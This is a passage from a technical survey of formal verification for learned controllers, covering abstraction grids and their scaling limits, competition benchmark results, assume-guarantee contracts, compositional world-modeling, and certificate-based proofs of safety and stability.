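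Verification then took much longer. For Mountain Car, it covered 1.3 million cells in 19 minutes, even though the starting positions spanned only 0.0001. The search reached its limit of 10 million cells after about four hours for the pole and about six hours for a platoon of four cars. The paper describes both properties as verified on the part searched, but since neither property has a time limit, the result for the whole system is unknown.

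*Trainify* combines this kind of training with refinement. It starts with large cells, trains the network, runs a model checker, splits the failing cells and trains again. It does not replay counterexamples, so it splits some cells because of spurious ones, which adds rounds of training. On six control tasks, it obtained a proof for all 16 combinations of network and property. Verisig 2.0 proved 8 of the 16 for conventionally trained controllers, but it did not support the property in six of the other eight, so the two results are not directly comparable.

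On Mountain Car with 200 units per layer, verification took 29 seconds, compared with 3,709 seconds for Verisig. Verisig was faster on B1, a small benchmark. Reward was higher than with conventional training in four of ten comparisons, equal in four and lower in two. Both decreases were about 12 percent, on B2, where the conventional controllers sometimes missed the target. *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Yang, Zheng and Chen, 2024) nevertheless lists inefficient training and suboptimal reward among the problems of methods that put verification inside the training loop.

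### Repairing a controller after a failed proof

Retraining changes a network's behaviour everywhere and can introduce new failures. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* presents a method called ReachECO that changes only selected cells. It works on controllers that already use one action per cell:

1. Compute the reachable sets forwards until a step could lead to an unsafe state.
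2. Try other actions in the cell where that step begins.
3. If none is safe, go back one step and look for an action that allows the system to stay safe for one step longer. A car that is already too fast to stop, for example, has to brake earlier.
4. Use a solver to choose one action per cell that satisfies all the repairs found so far, staying close to the original controller.
5. Resume the forward computation from the earliest step that the changes affect.

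The method returns either "unknown" or a repaired controller with a proof. It terminates if the cells, actions and time limit are finite. If it tries every action, it finds a repair whenever one exists within the abstraction.

On adaptive cruise control, ReachECO repaired all five controllers and proved them safe with no time limit. Their mean reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. The repairs took about 19 seconds and changed about 13 percent of the cells. When the method was given the set of states from which a crash is unavoidable, the repairs took 2 seconds and changed 8 percent of the cells. Retraining the same controllers with that information also led to a proof, but changed 97 percent of the cells.

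On a spacecraft docking task, proofs for three controllers took between 15 minutes and just over an hour. One controller needed no changes, one needed 5 cells changed, and one needed 3,309 changed, which was less than 0.001 percent of its cells. The last controller had been safe in only 76 percent of simulated runs, and its reward rose slightly after the repair. The rewards of the other two did not change.

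The third task was steering a car around two obstacles. The original controller had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs, but verification found a possible collision at the third step. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds and obtained a proof of safety. The simulated runs had almost never visited some of those cells, so the repair may have removed a rare real failure or only avoided a loose bound. All three systems have few variables, and the search takes much more computation when a repair has to come many steps before the failure.

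## Where one coarse model of the whole system stops working

Splitting cells is practical for a cart with one state variable. But a grid needs a cell for every combination of the variables' ranges, so the grid for a machine with many variables can fill a computer's memory before refinement starts.

### Counting the cells

With k cells per variable and n variables, a grid has k^n cells:

| State variables | 20 cells per variable | 100 cells per variable |
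|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 10^4 |
| 4 | 160,000 | 10^8 |
| 6 | 64 million | 10^12 |
| 14 | 1.6 × 10^18 | 10^28 |

*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes that a robot arm usually has at least two state variables per joint, a position and a velocity. An arm with seven joints then has at least 14, so the last row is not an extreme case. Even with six variables and 101 grid points for each, storing one number per point takes several terabytes.

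The tool also has to bound the neural network's output on each cell. At one millisecond per cell, 10^12 cells would take about 32 years, or 12 days on a thousand processors.

Storing the transitions also takes memory. If random noise can carry the system from any cell to any other, as normally distributed noise can, the model needs an entry for every pair of cells. A grid of 160,000 cells has 2.56 × 10^10 pairs for each action. With a lower and an upper bound of eight bytes each, that is about 410 GB per action. If the disturbance is bounded, the tool can store only the transitions that can occur, but their number still grows quickly with the number of variables. If a cell's successors span three cells along each variable, the cell has 81 transitions with four variables and 729 with six.

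Some systems allow a much smaller table. Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, assume that independent noise acts on each variable. The probability of landing in a cell is then a product with one factor per variable, so the model can store bounds for each variable separately. For |A| actions, the two formats need

- all pairs of cells: 2k^(2n)|A| numbers;
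- each variable separately: 2nk^(n+1)|A| numbers.

With four variables and 20 cells per variable, the separate format is 2,000 times smaller and needs about 205 MB per action. But every combination of cells still needs its own entries, so the total grows exponentially with the number of variables, n. The largest system in the experiments had four variables.

### What the 2025 competition tools handled

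ARCH-COMP has a category for stochastic models, separate from its category for neural networks. EasyChair's *ARCH26* (2026), the latest proceedings, contains no report on this category, so its newest results are in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Abate, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2025). In these benchmarks, the tools mostly choose the actions themselves. When a learned controller is fixed in advance, the computation is no longer multiplied by the number of actions, but the tool has to bound the network's outputs.

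The table shows results from IntervalMDP.jl on a desktop computer with 16 GB of memory. The gap is the average difference, in percentage points, between the upper and lower bounds on the probability of success.

| System | Variables | Cells | Total time | Best guaranteed probability | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol robot reaching a target | 2 | 441 | 4 seconds | 99.99% | 0.007 |
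| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 2,500 | 21 seconds | 47% | 64 |
| Automated anaesthesia | 3 | 4,800 | 1 second | 99.98% | 66 |
| Building temperature | 4 | 1,225 | under 1 second | 8% | 25 |
| Building temperature | 7 | 4,915,200 | 2.2 hours | below 10^-8 % | over 99.99 |
| Vehicle | 7 | 157,500 | 31 hours | 0 | not reported |

The controller for the seven-variable building has to keep one room within half a degree of 20 °C for six steps. Even with almost five million cells in the grid, most variables were divided into only eight cells each. A full table of pairs for this grid would take about 3 petabytes. The tool used the system's structure to reduce this to 781 MB, but the guarantee was still useless.

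Another tool, IMPaCT, does store a table of pairs. For a vehicle with three variables and 7,938 cells, it could leave out the cells in the target and the obstacles. With 30 actions, the remaining 5,562 cells still required 7.4 GB for the lower bounds and another 7.4 GB for the upper bounds.

A system with many variables can still be tractable if it can first be reduced to a few. This works when a few combinations of variables account for nearly all of the motion that affects the property. A third tool, SySCoRe, reduced the seven-variable building model to two variables and bounded the error this caused. With nine million cells, it guaranteed a probability of up to 0.973 and finished in 71 seconds. Abate and colleagues warn that implementations of this benchmark differ in their exact equations, so the comparison with IntervalMDP.jl is rough.

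### Loose bounds in small systems

An abstraction may not give a useful result even when the system has few variables. The oscillator has two variables, like the patrol robot, and its grid had over five times as many cells, but its average gap was still 64 points. The robot can cross half its arena in one step, so its exact position within a cell hardly affects whether it can reach the target. In other systems, two states in the same cell can have very different futures, and the bounds have to cover both.

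The vehicle's guarantee was zero because no cell lay entirely inside the target, so its arrival could never be confirmed in the model. Each cell was four units wide in both position variables. Halving the cell width along all seven variables would multiply the number of cells by 128, to about 20 million. Aligning the cell edges with the target might fix this without adding any cells, so it is worth trying before giving up on the grid.

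Interval models also add some looseness of their own, which the set-valued models of Gracia and Lahijanian reduce.

### Long time horizons

The abstraction does not track where the system is within its cell, so errors can build up with each step. In the gust example, after splitting D, the ten-step bound from C was about eight times the true worst case. Over 1,000 steps, the same model gives a bound of 9.4 percent, while the true worst case is about 0.2 percent. Once a real cart has settled near the centre, it takes three gusts within four steps to push it out of the safe stretch, but in the model two in a row are still enough.

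SySCoRe's best guarantee for the four-variable building also fell, from 0.973 to 0.958 and then to 0.847, as the competitors lengthened the horizon twice. Some of this drop occurs because staying within half a degree for longer is harder. On the seven-variable building, the guarantee fell only to 0.954, but computing time rose from 71 to 777 seconds.

### A changing number of objects

A grid also requires a fixed list of variables, but cars enter and leave a real road. An engineer can set a maximum number of cars and add a marker for whether each one is present, but the model then needs variables for all of them, and the proof doesn't cover roads with more cars than the maximum. If each car has four variables divided into 20 intervals each, one car needs 160,000 cells, two need 2.56 × 10^10, and six need about 1.7 × 10^31. Treating five of the six cars as interchangeable reduces this by a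 factor of at most 120.

A lane-change benchmark in the 2025 competition has two autonomous cars with five continuous variables each. At 20 cells per variable, a joint grid would have about 10^13 cells. The published results come from simulation instead. In one setting, a method designed for rare events estimated a collision probability of about 5 in 10 million, while ordinary random simulation found no collisions. The rare-event figure is a statistical estimate, not a proof covering every run. The model also has no variables for the human-driven cars around the gap both autonomous cars are trying to enter.

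Manganaris and colleagues report that researchers have explored formal methods for several interacting learned controllers far less than for single ones.

### A large grid is not the same as a hard problem

People who say that verification "does not scale" may mean that the finite model is too large or that the problem is computationally hard. A problem is computationally hard if no algorithm can solve every instance quickly relative to the length of its description. Searching a finite graph for an unsafe state is easy by this standard, because the time grows roughly in proportion to the number of cells and arrows. But a short description of the system, such as 14 equations, can produce an enormous graph.

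If 50 carts run on separate tracks, each with its own controller and disturbance, a joint grid with four cells per cart has 4^50 cells, or about 10^30. Yet safety can be proved in one line, because every cart's next position lies in [-0.6, 0.6].

Verification can also be hard when the model has only one cell, because deciding whether a ReLU network can produce an output in a given set is NP-complete. This result concerns the worst case, and it rules out a fast general method only if P and NP are different, which nobody has proved. A faster algorithm would speed up the check on each cell but would not reduce the number of cells.

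Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer (2025), in *An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits*, proved a limit on the size itself, without any assumption about P and NP. They treat an abstraction as a form of lossy compression. It replaces an exact starting state with a cell, and then returns all the paths that the abstraction allows from that cell. The error D is the squared distance between the real run and the furthest of these paths, averaged over time steps and starting states. For a deterministic system with n variables and no inputs, the number of cells N satisfies

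N ≥ (c/D)^(n/2),

where c depends on the system, the starting states, the time horizon and n. Halving the typical distance divides D by four and therefore multiplies the minimum by 2^n. Halving every cell of a grid in every direction multiplies the number of cells by the same factor, so cleverer cell shapes cannot avoid exponential growth at a fixed accuracy and horizon.

However, a proof may not need an accurate picture of every run. Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer describe a stable system whose runs all approach a central point. Nested rings around that point can serve as cells, with arrows leading only inwards. The number of rings depends on how close to the centre the runs must get and how quickly they approach it, so a system with more variables need not have more rings. The rings are enough to prove that every run ends up near the centre, though they give little information about its route.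 They come from a function whose value shrinks at every step, and many certificates use the same idea.

### An exchange about coarse-graining

The same issues arise for systems far larger than a vehicle. In *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023), David Dalrymple proposed checking an advanced AI's plans against a formal model of the world. He argued that only a proof about all states can rule out failures in unfamiliar ones. For an uncertain world, he suggested using stochastic model checking to bound the probability of catastrophe.

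A commenter doubted that this was feasible even in principle, because tools such as COOL-MC run the network at every reachable state, and a model of the world would have far too many states. The commenter thought the verifier could stay within a computing budget either by stopping early, which would leave some combinations of state and action unchecked, or by coarse-graining the model, which would make the result depend on the quality of the coarse-graining.

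Dalrymple agreed that verification needs coarse-graining, that a computer would probably learn most of the groupings, and that tighter bounds take more computing time. But he replied that a tool can compute sound probability bounds in finite time, even for a model with uncountably many states. He argued that if the bounds are too loose to justify confidence in the AI's policy, nobody releases the policy, so the failure is "a flop rather than a foom", meaning a disappointment rather than a runaway AI.

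He is right about soundness. A poor choice of cells makes a properly constructed bound looser, but not false. The four-cell and five-cell bounds for the cart in gusts were far apart, but both were true. Even an unfinished search can give a valid bound if the tool counts every unexplored move as a failure. Either a person or a neural network can choose the cells, as long as the tool bounds every move out of every cell. Learned transition probabilities could make the bound false, because they could be wrong.

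But a sound bound can still be useless. "The probability of failure is between 0 and 1" is sound for every system and takes no computation. IntervalMDP.jl took over two hours to produce a result for the seven-variable building that is nearly as uninformative. The commenter's concern therefore still applies to usefulness, since the quality of the coarse-graining determines whether the bound is informative.

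Dalrymple pointed the commenter to interval MDPs and to the paper by Lavaei and colleagues on learning with a finite model that is never constructed. That paper only partly answers the question, because it uses a uniform grid instead of a learned one and its error bound can be too loose to be informative. In practice, the "flop" argument that a loose bound is harmless holds only if people hold back a system that fails the check. If every check is inconclusive, they may be tempted to release it anyway.

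The two largely agreed on scaling. Dalrymple did not expect existing model-checking methods to scale well. He thought AI would have to help search for proofs, and those proofs would combine several kinds of argument instead of relying on one coarse model. He thought the hard part was building world models out of parts that fit together.

### What specialists conclude

Abate, who has worked on abstractions of stochastic systems since the 2000s, calls scalability their main difficulty. Current algorithms build either small abstractions slowly or large ones quickly. He concludes that engineers should use abstractions "only when appropriate" and recommends certificates as an alternative that may avoid the growth in states. His paper promotes certificates, but the competition results support his assessment of abstraction. IntervalMDP.jl built nearly five million cells in six seconds for one seven-variable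 system and 157,500 cells in five hours for the other, but neither abstraction gave a useful guarantee.

Manganaris and colleagues rank discrete abstraction as the most formal but least scalable of the main approaches to verifying learned robot controllers. It supports the widest range of temporal properties, but they call the assumption that a discrete model can represent the environment faithfully "burdensome and unrealistic in most cases". This criticism combines two issues, because a sound abstraction does not need to be faithful in every detail, but it does need a trustworthy description of how the environment moves, as many other verification methods do.

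*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) likewise describes guarantees of its kind as currently tractable only for problems with a finite set of actions and either discrete states or a few continuous variables.

### When to choose another method

A single coarse model of the whole system is probably the wrong tool if any of these is true:

- The grid is too large. To estimate its size, choose cells small enough that several fit inside the target and the narrowest safe gap, then multiply the numbers for all the variables. The largest grid in the 2025 competition report had 16 million cells.
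- More than about four variables affect the property, and nobody has found a smaller model with a useful error bound.
- The transition table does not fit in memory, and the system has no structure, such as independent noise, that would shrink it.
- Bounding the network on every cell would take too long. Time a few hundred cells and multiply before starting the full computation.
- The bounds are already loose on a simplified version with two or three variables, and aligning the cells, splitting them or changing the model format does not help.
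- The bound on failure climbs towards 1 as the horizon grows, while failures in simulation remain rare.
- The number of objects can change, and the property has to hold however many there are.

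## Splitting the system into parts

The 50 carts on separate tracks were easy to verify because no cart affected another. The parts of a real machine usually affect each other, but often only weakly or through a few variables, and a proof can use that fact.

### One distribution per variable

The simplest kind of splitting keeps the joint grid and divides only the transition table. Nazeri and colleagues do this by storing bounds for each variable separately. With four variables and 20 intervals per variable, their factored IMDP has 4 × 20 = 80 entries for each cell and action, while an ordinary ("flat") IMDP has up to 160,000.

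The format relies on independent noise, a condition that Nazeri and colleagues write as

x_i' = f_i(x, u, v_i).

The next value of variable i may depend on the whole current state x and the action u, but its noise v_i must be independent of the noise in the other variables. Suppose two carts are both at x = 1, and a single gust pushes both out of the safe stretch with probability 0.01. A factored model treats the two exits as independent and gives their joint probability as 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. If a mission fails only when both carts leave, the model's bound on the risk is 100 times too low. A change of coordinates sometimes restores independence.

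Nazeri and colleagues compared flat and factored models on five systems, building both from the same simulated data. The guarantees below are lower bounds, with 95 percent confidence, on the probability of success from one starting state. The sample counts are per cell and action.

| System | Cells | Memory in MB: flat, factored | Guarantee with 1,000 samples: flat, factored | Guarantee with 25,000 samples: flat, factored |
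|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator (a mass on a line) | 2,601 | 32, 11 | 90.1%, 91.8% | 99.6%, 99.7% |
| Pendulum | 40,000 | 162, 35 | 35.0%, 49.4% | 89.3%, 90.8% |
| Mountain Car | 250,000 | 369, 140 | 7.4%, 9.4% | 88.8%, 90.2% |
| Unicycle | 125,000 | 6,197, 401 | 0.1%, 26.8% | 86.1%, 92.2% |
| Planar robot | 810,000 | 80,202, 3,393 | out of memory, 50.2% | out of memory, 86.8% |

The factored model of the planar robot took over 23 times less memory than the flat one. The largest gain in the guarantee is 25 percentage points according to the paper's abstract, but the unicycle gained nearly 27 with 1,000 samples. The factored bounds are tighter for two reasons. A sample counts fully towards a flat cell only if its margin of error fits inside the cell along every axis, whereas the factored method checks one axis at a time. The factored model also has fewer bounds to estimate, so each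 can use a larger share of the permitted 5 percent chance of error. The gap between the two methods narrows with more data.

The joint grid remains, so the solver still computes a value for each of the robot's 810,000 cells. Taking 25,000 samples for each cell and action requires about 180 billion simulated moves. Sampling could be reduced further when a variable depends on only some of the others. The robot's motion along one axis does not depend on its position and speed along the other, so its bounds need only 30 × 30 = 900 starting combinations instead of 810,000. Nazeri and colleagues leave this to future work.

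### Contracts between components

Contracts can remove the joint grid altogether. A contract states that a component guarantees one thing provided its neighbours guarantee another. Researchers call this style of proof assume-guarantee reasoning, and Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, credit it to the computer scientist Amir Pnueli. In their version, each component has a safe set, an assumption about its input and a guarantee about its output. It has to meet two conditions:

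- if its state is in the safe set and its input meets the assumption, its next state is in the safe set;
- if its state is in the safe set, its output meets the guarantee.

The final check is that the components' guarantees, together with any assumption about the outside world, imply what each component assumes about its input. If all these checks succeed, the whole system stays safe, and the proof doesn't require listing joint states.

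Consider two carts that push on each other:

x_1' = 0.5x_1 + k x_2 + w_1

x_2' = 0.5x_2 + k x_1 + w_2

Each disturbance lies in [-0.1, 0.1], and the coupling strength k is at least 0. Each cart's contract is to stay in [-1, 1] if the other does. Under that assumption, a cart's next distance from the centre is at most 0.5 + k + 0.1, so the contract holds whenever k is at most 0.4. If k is larger, two carts that both start at 1 can leave [-1, 1] in one step. Checking the carts separately therefore gives the exact limit on k in this example.

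Induction over time proves that both carts stay safe, even though each cart's contract assumes the other is safe. Both carts start in the safe stretch, and if both are safe at one step, their contracts guarantee that both are safe at the next. Without the induction, the argument would be circular, because "cart 1 is safe if cart 2 is" and "cart 2 is safe if cart 1 is" are both true when neither cart is safe.

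This works only if a component responds to its neighbours with a delay. Capucci and Myers ensure this by modelling components as Moore machines, whose output depends on the current state but not on the current input. If there were no delay and the only rules were x_1' = x_2' and x_2' = x_1', each cart would be safe at the next step provided the other was, but both could jump to 5 without breaking either rule.

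Induction over time also does not prove that something eventually happens. Suppose each of two cars at a junction has a contract that it will go once the other has gone. Both contracts hold even if both cars wait forever.

If ten carts form a ring, each pushed by a single neighbour, the proof needs ten local checks, or just one if the carts are identical. A joint grid with four cells per cart would have 4^10 cells, more than a million.

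In a local check, the neighbour's push is an extra disturbance between -k and k, so any earlier method for a single cart can handle it. With the separate interval bounds and cells of width h, the next position is at most 0.6 + 0.7h + k. For k = 0.3, the proof needs cells no wider than 1/7, or 14 per cart. Ten carts need 140 cells, compared with about 290 billion in a joint grid of the same spacing. But looser bounds on the network reduce the amount of coupling the proof can tolerate. With only four cells per cart, the proof fails as soon as k exceeds 0.05.

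### Small-gain conditions

The contract for the two carts used the range [-1, 1] because that was the property to prove. When nobody knows in advance what each component can guarantee, a small-gain condition shows whether the components' effects on each other die out or build up.

Suppose cart 2 stays within a distance b_2 of the centre. In the long run, cart 1 then stays within a distance b_1 that satisfies b_1 = 0.5b_1 + k b_2 + 0.1, which gives

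b_1 = 2k b_2 + 0.2.

The factor 2k is cart 1's gain, which is how strongly it amplifies its neighbour's movements. Cart 2 has the same gain, so an influence that travels round the loop returns multiplied by (2k)². The small-gain condition requires this product to be less than 1, so k must be less than 0.5. Both carts then settle within 0.2/(1 - 2k) of the centre. This distance is 1 at k = 0.4 and 2 at k = 0.45, the second of which is outside the safe stretch. Meeting the condition therefore shows that the movements stay bounded, but proving safety also requires checking that the bound lies within the safe stretch.

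The gains can also be unequal. Suppose cart 2 pushes cart 1 with strength 0.8, while cart 1 pushes cart 2 with strength only 0.1. The gains are 1.6 and 0.2, and their product is 0.32. The original contract fails, because cart 1 could reach 0.5 + 0.8 + 0.1 = 1.4. A different contract works, in which cart 1 promises to stay within 1 and cart 2 within 0.5:

- cart 1 reaches at most 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1;
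- cart 2 reaches at most 0.25 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.45.

The proof then covers only runs in which cart 2 starts within 0.5 of the centre. Finding compatible promises is often harder than checking them.

Capucci and Myers derive a similar rule for Lyapunov functions. These functions measure how far a system is from rest, and they shrink over time except for a limited increase caused by inputs. When one component feeds another, the second's assumptions about its input may exceed what the outside world ensures, but only by as much as the components' guarantees can cover. Capucci and Myers call this allowance slack. Slack adds up as an engineer connects more components, and the whole system is stable if the total stays below the rate at which the function shrinks.

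The carts have a simple equivalent. Without coupling or disturbances, |x_1| + |x_2| halves at each step. Coupling adds back at most a fraction k of the sum's previous value, so the sum still shrinks if k < 0.5.

The paper's theorem applies to continuous-time systems. Its worked example connects two stable systems in a chain and recovers a known result in control theory. The paper develops the algebra of such proofs and leaves practical tools to future work.

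### Strong coupling and shared limits

A common objection is that decomposition works only on systems that have little need for it. Components that strongly affect each other may have no useful separate contracts, and some properties belong to the system as a whole.

Reversing one of the pushes between the carts shows how strong coupling can defeat separate contracts:

x_1' = 0.5x_1 + 0.45x_2 + w_1

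x_2' = 0.5x_2 - 0.45x_1 + w_2

Suppose both carts start at the centre. If each contract mentions only the other cart's range, a bound of d on both distances becomes 0.95d + 0.1 at the next step. The bound exceeds 1 after 14 steps, so the proof fails, even though the carts are safe because the two pushes partly cancel. Without disturbances, each step multiplies x_1² + x_2² by 0.4525, which multiplies the distance of (x_1, x_2) from the origin by about 0.673. The disturbances add at most 0.142 to this distance at each step. If the distance starts at 1 or less, it never exceeds 1, so both carts stay safe forever.

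One way to handle tightly coupled parts is to treat them as a single component. The two carts then form a system with two variables, small enough for a joint grid, and contracts can connect the pair to the rest of the system. The amount of computation depends mainly on the size of the largest group rather than the number of groups.

Another reply is to write contracts that keep more information than a range. Squaring the equations without disturbances gives

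x_1'² = 0.25x_1² + 0.45x_1x_2 + 0.2025x_2²

x_2'² = 0.25x_2² - 0.45x_1x_2 + 0.2025x_1².

The x_1x_2 terms cancel when we add them. Dissipativity arguments work this way, treating a quantity such as x_i² as stored energy and the coupling terms as energy that components exchange. Nazeri and colleagues list dissipativity arguments and small-gain conditions as established ways to combine abstractions of subsystems.

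Contracts that hold for each part may be too weak to prove a property of the whole system. Suppose ten uncoupled carts share a power supply, and each uses power equal to the size of its action, 0.7|x|. If every cart stays within 1 of the centre, the total could still reach 7, so these contracts do not prove a limit of 5. Giving each cart a power budget of 0.5 does prove it, provided that every cart starts within about 0.71 of the centre. But this excludes harmless cases, such as one cart at 1 with the others near 0. A supervisor that moves unused budget between carts could allow these cases, but it would also need to be verified.

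Some system-wide properties are easy to split into properties of individual components. If each of ten components fails with probability at most 1 percent, the probability that at least one fails is at most 10 percent. This bound holds even if the failures share a cause.

No decomposition method works for every system. Nazeri and colleagues note that the benefit of decomposition depends on the size of the subsystems, how they connect, and which properties the composition rule supports. If the local checks fail, the result is inconclusive, as it is when an abstraction is too coarse. The engineer can merge components and try again, but merging everything into one group brings back the original state-space problem.

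### Splitting a task into stages

A long task can also be split into successive stages. In *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) trained a separate neural network for each stage, along with a proof that the stage succeeds with at least a certain probability. Each proof uses a supermartingale, a function whose expected value falls as the system runs.

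The test environment was a square floor divided into nine rooms. An agent subject to random disturbances had to travel from one corner room to the one diagonally opposite without touching a wall. A network trained on the whole journey occasionally hit a wall, and the verification method could not prove any guarantee for it.

Their algorithm, CLAPS, replaces the journey with a graph. Each node is a small region in the middle of a room, and each edge is a task of the form "reach the next region without touching a wall". The algorithm works forwards from the start:

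1. It trains a network and a proof for an edge, searching for the highest success probability it can prove.
2. It multiplies this probability by the best bound already found for reaching the start of the edge.
3. It keeps the best result for each node and doesn't train edges from nodes whose bound is already below the required probability.

The guarantees for each stage can be multiplied because each proof covers every starting point in its region, so the next proof applies wherever the agent arrives. The best route had three stages, with guarantees of 72.3, 61.5 and 74.5 percent, for an overall guarantee of 33.0 percent. The choice of stages mattered because the algorithm could not verify the simplest route, which went through another corner room.

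A guarantee of 33 percent is far too low for a safety-critical machine, although none of the plotted runs of the three networks hit a wall. Longer tasks lower the guarantee further. Ten stages at 75 percent each give an overall guarantee of under 6 percent, and an overall guarantee of 99 percent would require about 99.9 percent for each stage. Žikelić and colleagues therefore also proved a tighter bound on the success probability that each certificate implies.

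CLAPS handles only tasks built from "reach this while avoiding that" goals, combined in sequence or as alternatives. It may not find a controller, and its bounds may be loose. Capucci and Myers point to supermartingale methods from 2024 and 2025 that cover a wider class of properties, including tasks that repeat forever. They hope to extend assume-guarantee reasoning to these methods but have not yet done so.

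### Composing models of the world

All of these methods assume that someone has written compatible models of the parts. For a large system this is difficult, because experts describe different parts in different mathematical languages. A model of a power grid, for example, combines electrical equations, random weather and switches that are either on or off.

Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, and the mathematician Owen Lynch set out a research programme on this problem in *Towards a Research Program on Compositional World-Modeling* (davidad and Lynch, 2023). They propose several kinds of model instead of one universal kind. Each would have its own useful theorems, and formal translations would link them. An engineer could then translate a smooth model into a more general form and connect it to a stochastic one.

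The programme also links models at different levels of detail. A complete model of a grid would be too large to solve, but its meaning would be precise, so people could rigorously compare simpler models with it. Capucci and Myers prove that if a map from a detailed component to a coarse one preserves behaviour, and the coarse component meets its contract, then the detailed component meets the corresponding contract. In principle, an engineer could verify a battery controller against a coarse model of the transmission lines and later replace that model with a detailed one, without repeating the rest of the proof.

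The mathematics relies on category theory, which studies how structures relate and combine. A framework in this programme has to define what a system is, how to compare systems and how to connect them. *Towards a double operadic theory of systems* (Libkind and Myers, 2025) presents a general framework that covers all three, with detailed examples for Moore machines and Petri nets (diagrams of how resources move through a process). Capucci and Myers's contract rules build on this framework.

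*CatColab* (Patterson, 2024) announces an open-source modelling tool for people without training in category theory and describes it as under heavy development. *Safeguarded AI Meeting* (2025) reports a demonstration of how to build models with the tool.

Much of the original plan is unfinished. In 2023, davidad and Lynch stated several of its foundations as conjectures, including that one framework could combine continuous random motion, sudden jumps and reasoning about interventions. They expected some early benefits but said the programme could supply "decades of work". Dalrymple (2024), in *Programme Discussion Report*, judged that existing modelling languages could not adequately express probabilistic models of real systems, let alone proofs about neural controllers in those systems.

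The UK research agency ARIA has since funded much of this work. According to Azimuth's *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), the main project dropped most of its theory teams and narrowed to core software, the framework of Libkind and Myers, and example applications. In May 2026, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* still listed as aims a common basis for different modelling languages and a library of results about combining them. The funding was due to end in late 2027.

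## Proving the property with a certificate instead of a finite model

Splitting a system makes each finite model smaller, but a certificate avoids building finite models at all. A certificate is a function V that assigns a number to every state and satisfies a few inequalities that together imply the property. Each inequality concerns a single step of motion, so nobody has to search a graph of cells for bad paths. The hard part is finding V and checking that the inequalities hold at every state.

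### Functions that prove safety, stability and arrival

For safety, the certificate is a barrier function B. It has to satisfy three conditions:

- B ≤ 0 at every starting state;
- B > 0 at every unsafe state;
- if B(x) ≤ 0, then B(x') ≤ 0 for every next state x' that the disturbance allows.

The proof is by induction. A run starts with B ≤ 0, the third condition keeps B ≤ 0 at every step, and the second means the run never reaches an unsafe state. For the cart with disturbances up to 0.1, B(x) = x² - 1 works. A cart in [-1, 1] moves into [-0.6, 0.6], where B is at most -0.64.

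A Lyapunov function V proves stability, which means that runs settle at a resting point. V is zero at that point, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step until the system comes to rest. If V and the motion are continuous and the states are bounded, then for any r > 0, however small, V falls by at least some fixed amount at every step taken while V > r. V can't go below zero, so it reaches r or less after finitely many steps, and it stays there because it never rises. Without disturbances, V(x) = x² proves that the cart settles at the centre, because each step divides V by four.

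To prove that a system reaches a goal, engineers use a ranking function, an idea from proofs that computer programs terminate. The function is never negative and falls by at least a fixed amount per step until the system reaches the goal. If the cart's goal is to come within 0.25 of the centre, V(x) = |x| is a ranking function. Outside the goal, the cart's next distance is at most 0.5|x| + 0.1, so V falls by more than 0.025 per step. Since V starts at 1 or less, the cart arrives within 30 steps. The direct calculation gave four steps, and the certificate's estimate is much higher because it is based on the slowest fall at every step.

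### A bound on the probability of failure

When gusts can push the cart off the safe stretch, the property is false, so no barrier function of this kind exists. A certificate can still bound the probability of failure. The basic tool is the supermartingale, a quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its current value. If V is a nonnegative supermartingale and is at least 1 at every unsafe state, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from x_0 is at most V(x_0).

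This doesn't help with the cart, because the gusts will eventually push it out from any position, so no bound below 1 is valid. With a time limit, V can be allowed to rise slightly. Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023), in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems*, describe the standard result. Suppose that V is never negative, that it is at least 1 outside the safe set, and that its expected value rises by at most c in one step from any safe state. Then

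probability of failure within T steps ≤ V(x_0) + cT.

To prove this, we freeze each run as soon as it becomes unsafe. The expected value of V still rises by at most c per step, so after T steps it is at most V(x_0) + cT. At that point, V is at least 1 for every run that failed and at least 0 for every other run, so its expected value is at least the probability of failure.

Try V(x) = x² on the cart, where a gust of 0.6 comes with probability 0.01 and the disturbance is otherwise within 0.1. For x ≥ 0, the expected rise is at most

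0.99(0.5x + 0.1)² + 0.01(0.5x + 0.6)² - x² = 0.017175 - 0.75(x - 0.07)².

A square is never negative, so the rise never exceeds c = 0.017175. The rise is even smaller for negative x, because a gust then pushes the cart back towards the centre. Since V(0) = 0, a cart that starts at the centre fails within ten steps with probability at most 17 percent.

Other functions give very different bounds:

| Method | Ten-step bound from x = 0 | Ten-step bound from x = 0.9 |
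|---|---|---|
| V = x² | 17% | 98% |
| V = x^8 | 1.1% | 44% |
| V = 0 inside the safe stretch, 1 outside | 10% | 10% |
| Five cells, from the earlier calculation | 0.089% | 1.08% |

V = x^8 gives a good bound for a cart that starts at the centre because it stays close to zero until the cart is near the edge. Its expected rise is largest at x = 0.37, where it is about 0.00113. The third function jumps from 0 to 1. A cart above 0.8 has a 1 percent chance of leaving at the next step, so c is 0.01, and the formula adds this amount ten times even if the cart is rarely above 0.8.

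All these bounds for a start at the centre are far too high. Leaving the safe stretch from there takes at least three gusts, and the chance of three or more gusts in ten steps is below 0.012 percent. The five-cell model gives a tighter bound than the certificates because it computes a separate risk for each cell and each number of remaining steps, while a certificate uses the worst rise anywhere in the safe stretch at every step.

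Completing the square proved the inequality for every x ≥ 0 without a grid. Sum-of-squares programming automates this by searching for a polynomial V whose conditions a computer can rewrite as sums of squares. For polynomial motion, this search is often a convex optimisation problem, which solvers handle well. But the number of terms grows quickly as variables are added. A polynomial of degree 8 has up to 45 terms with two variables and up to 319,770 with 14.

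### Reaching a goal with a minimum probability

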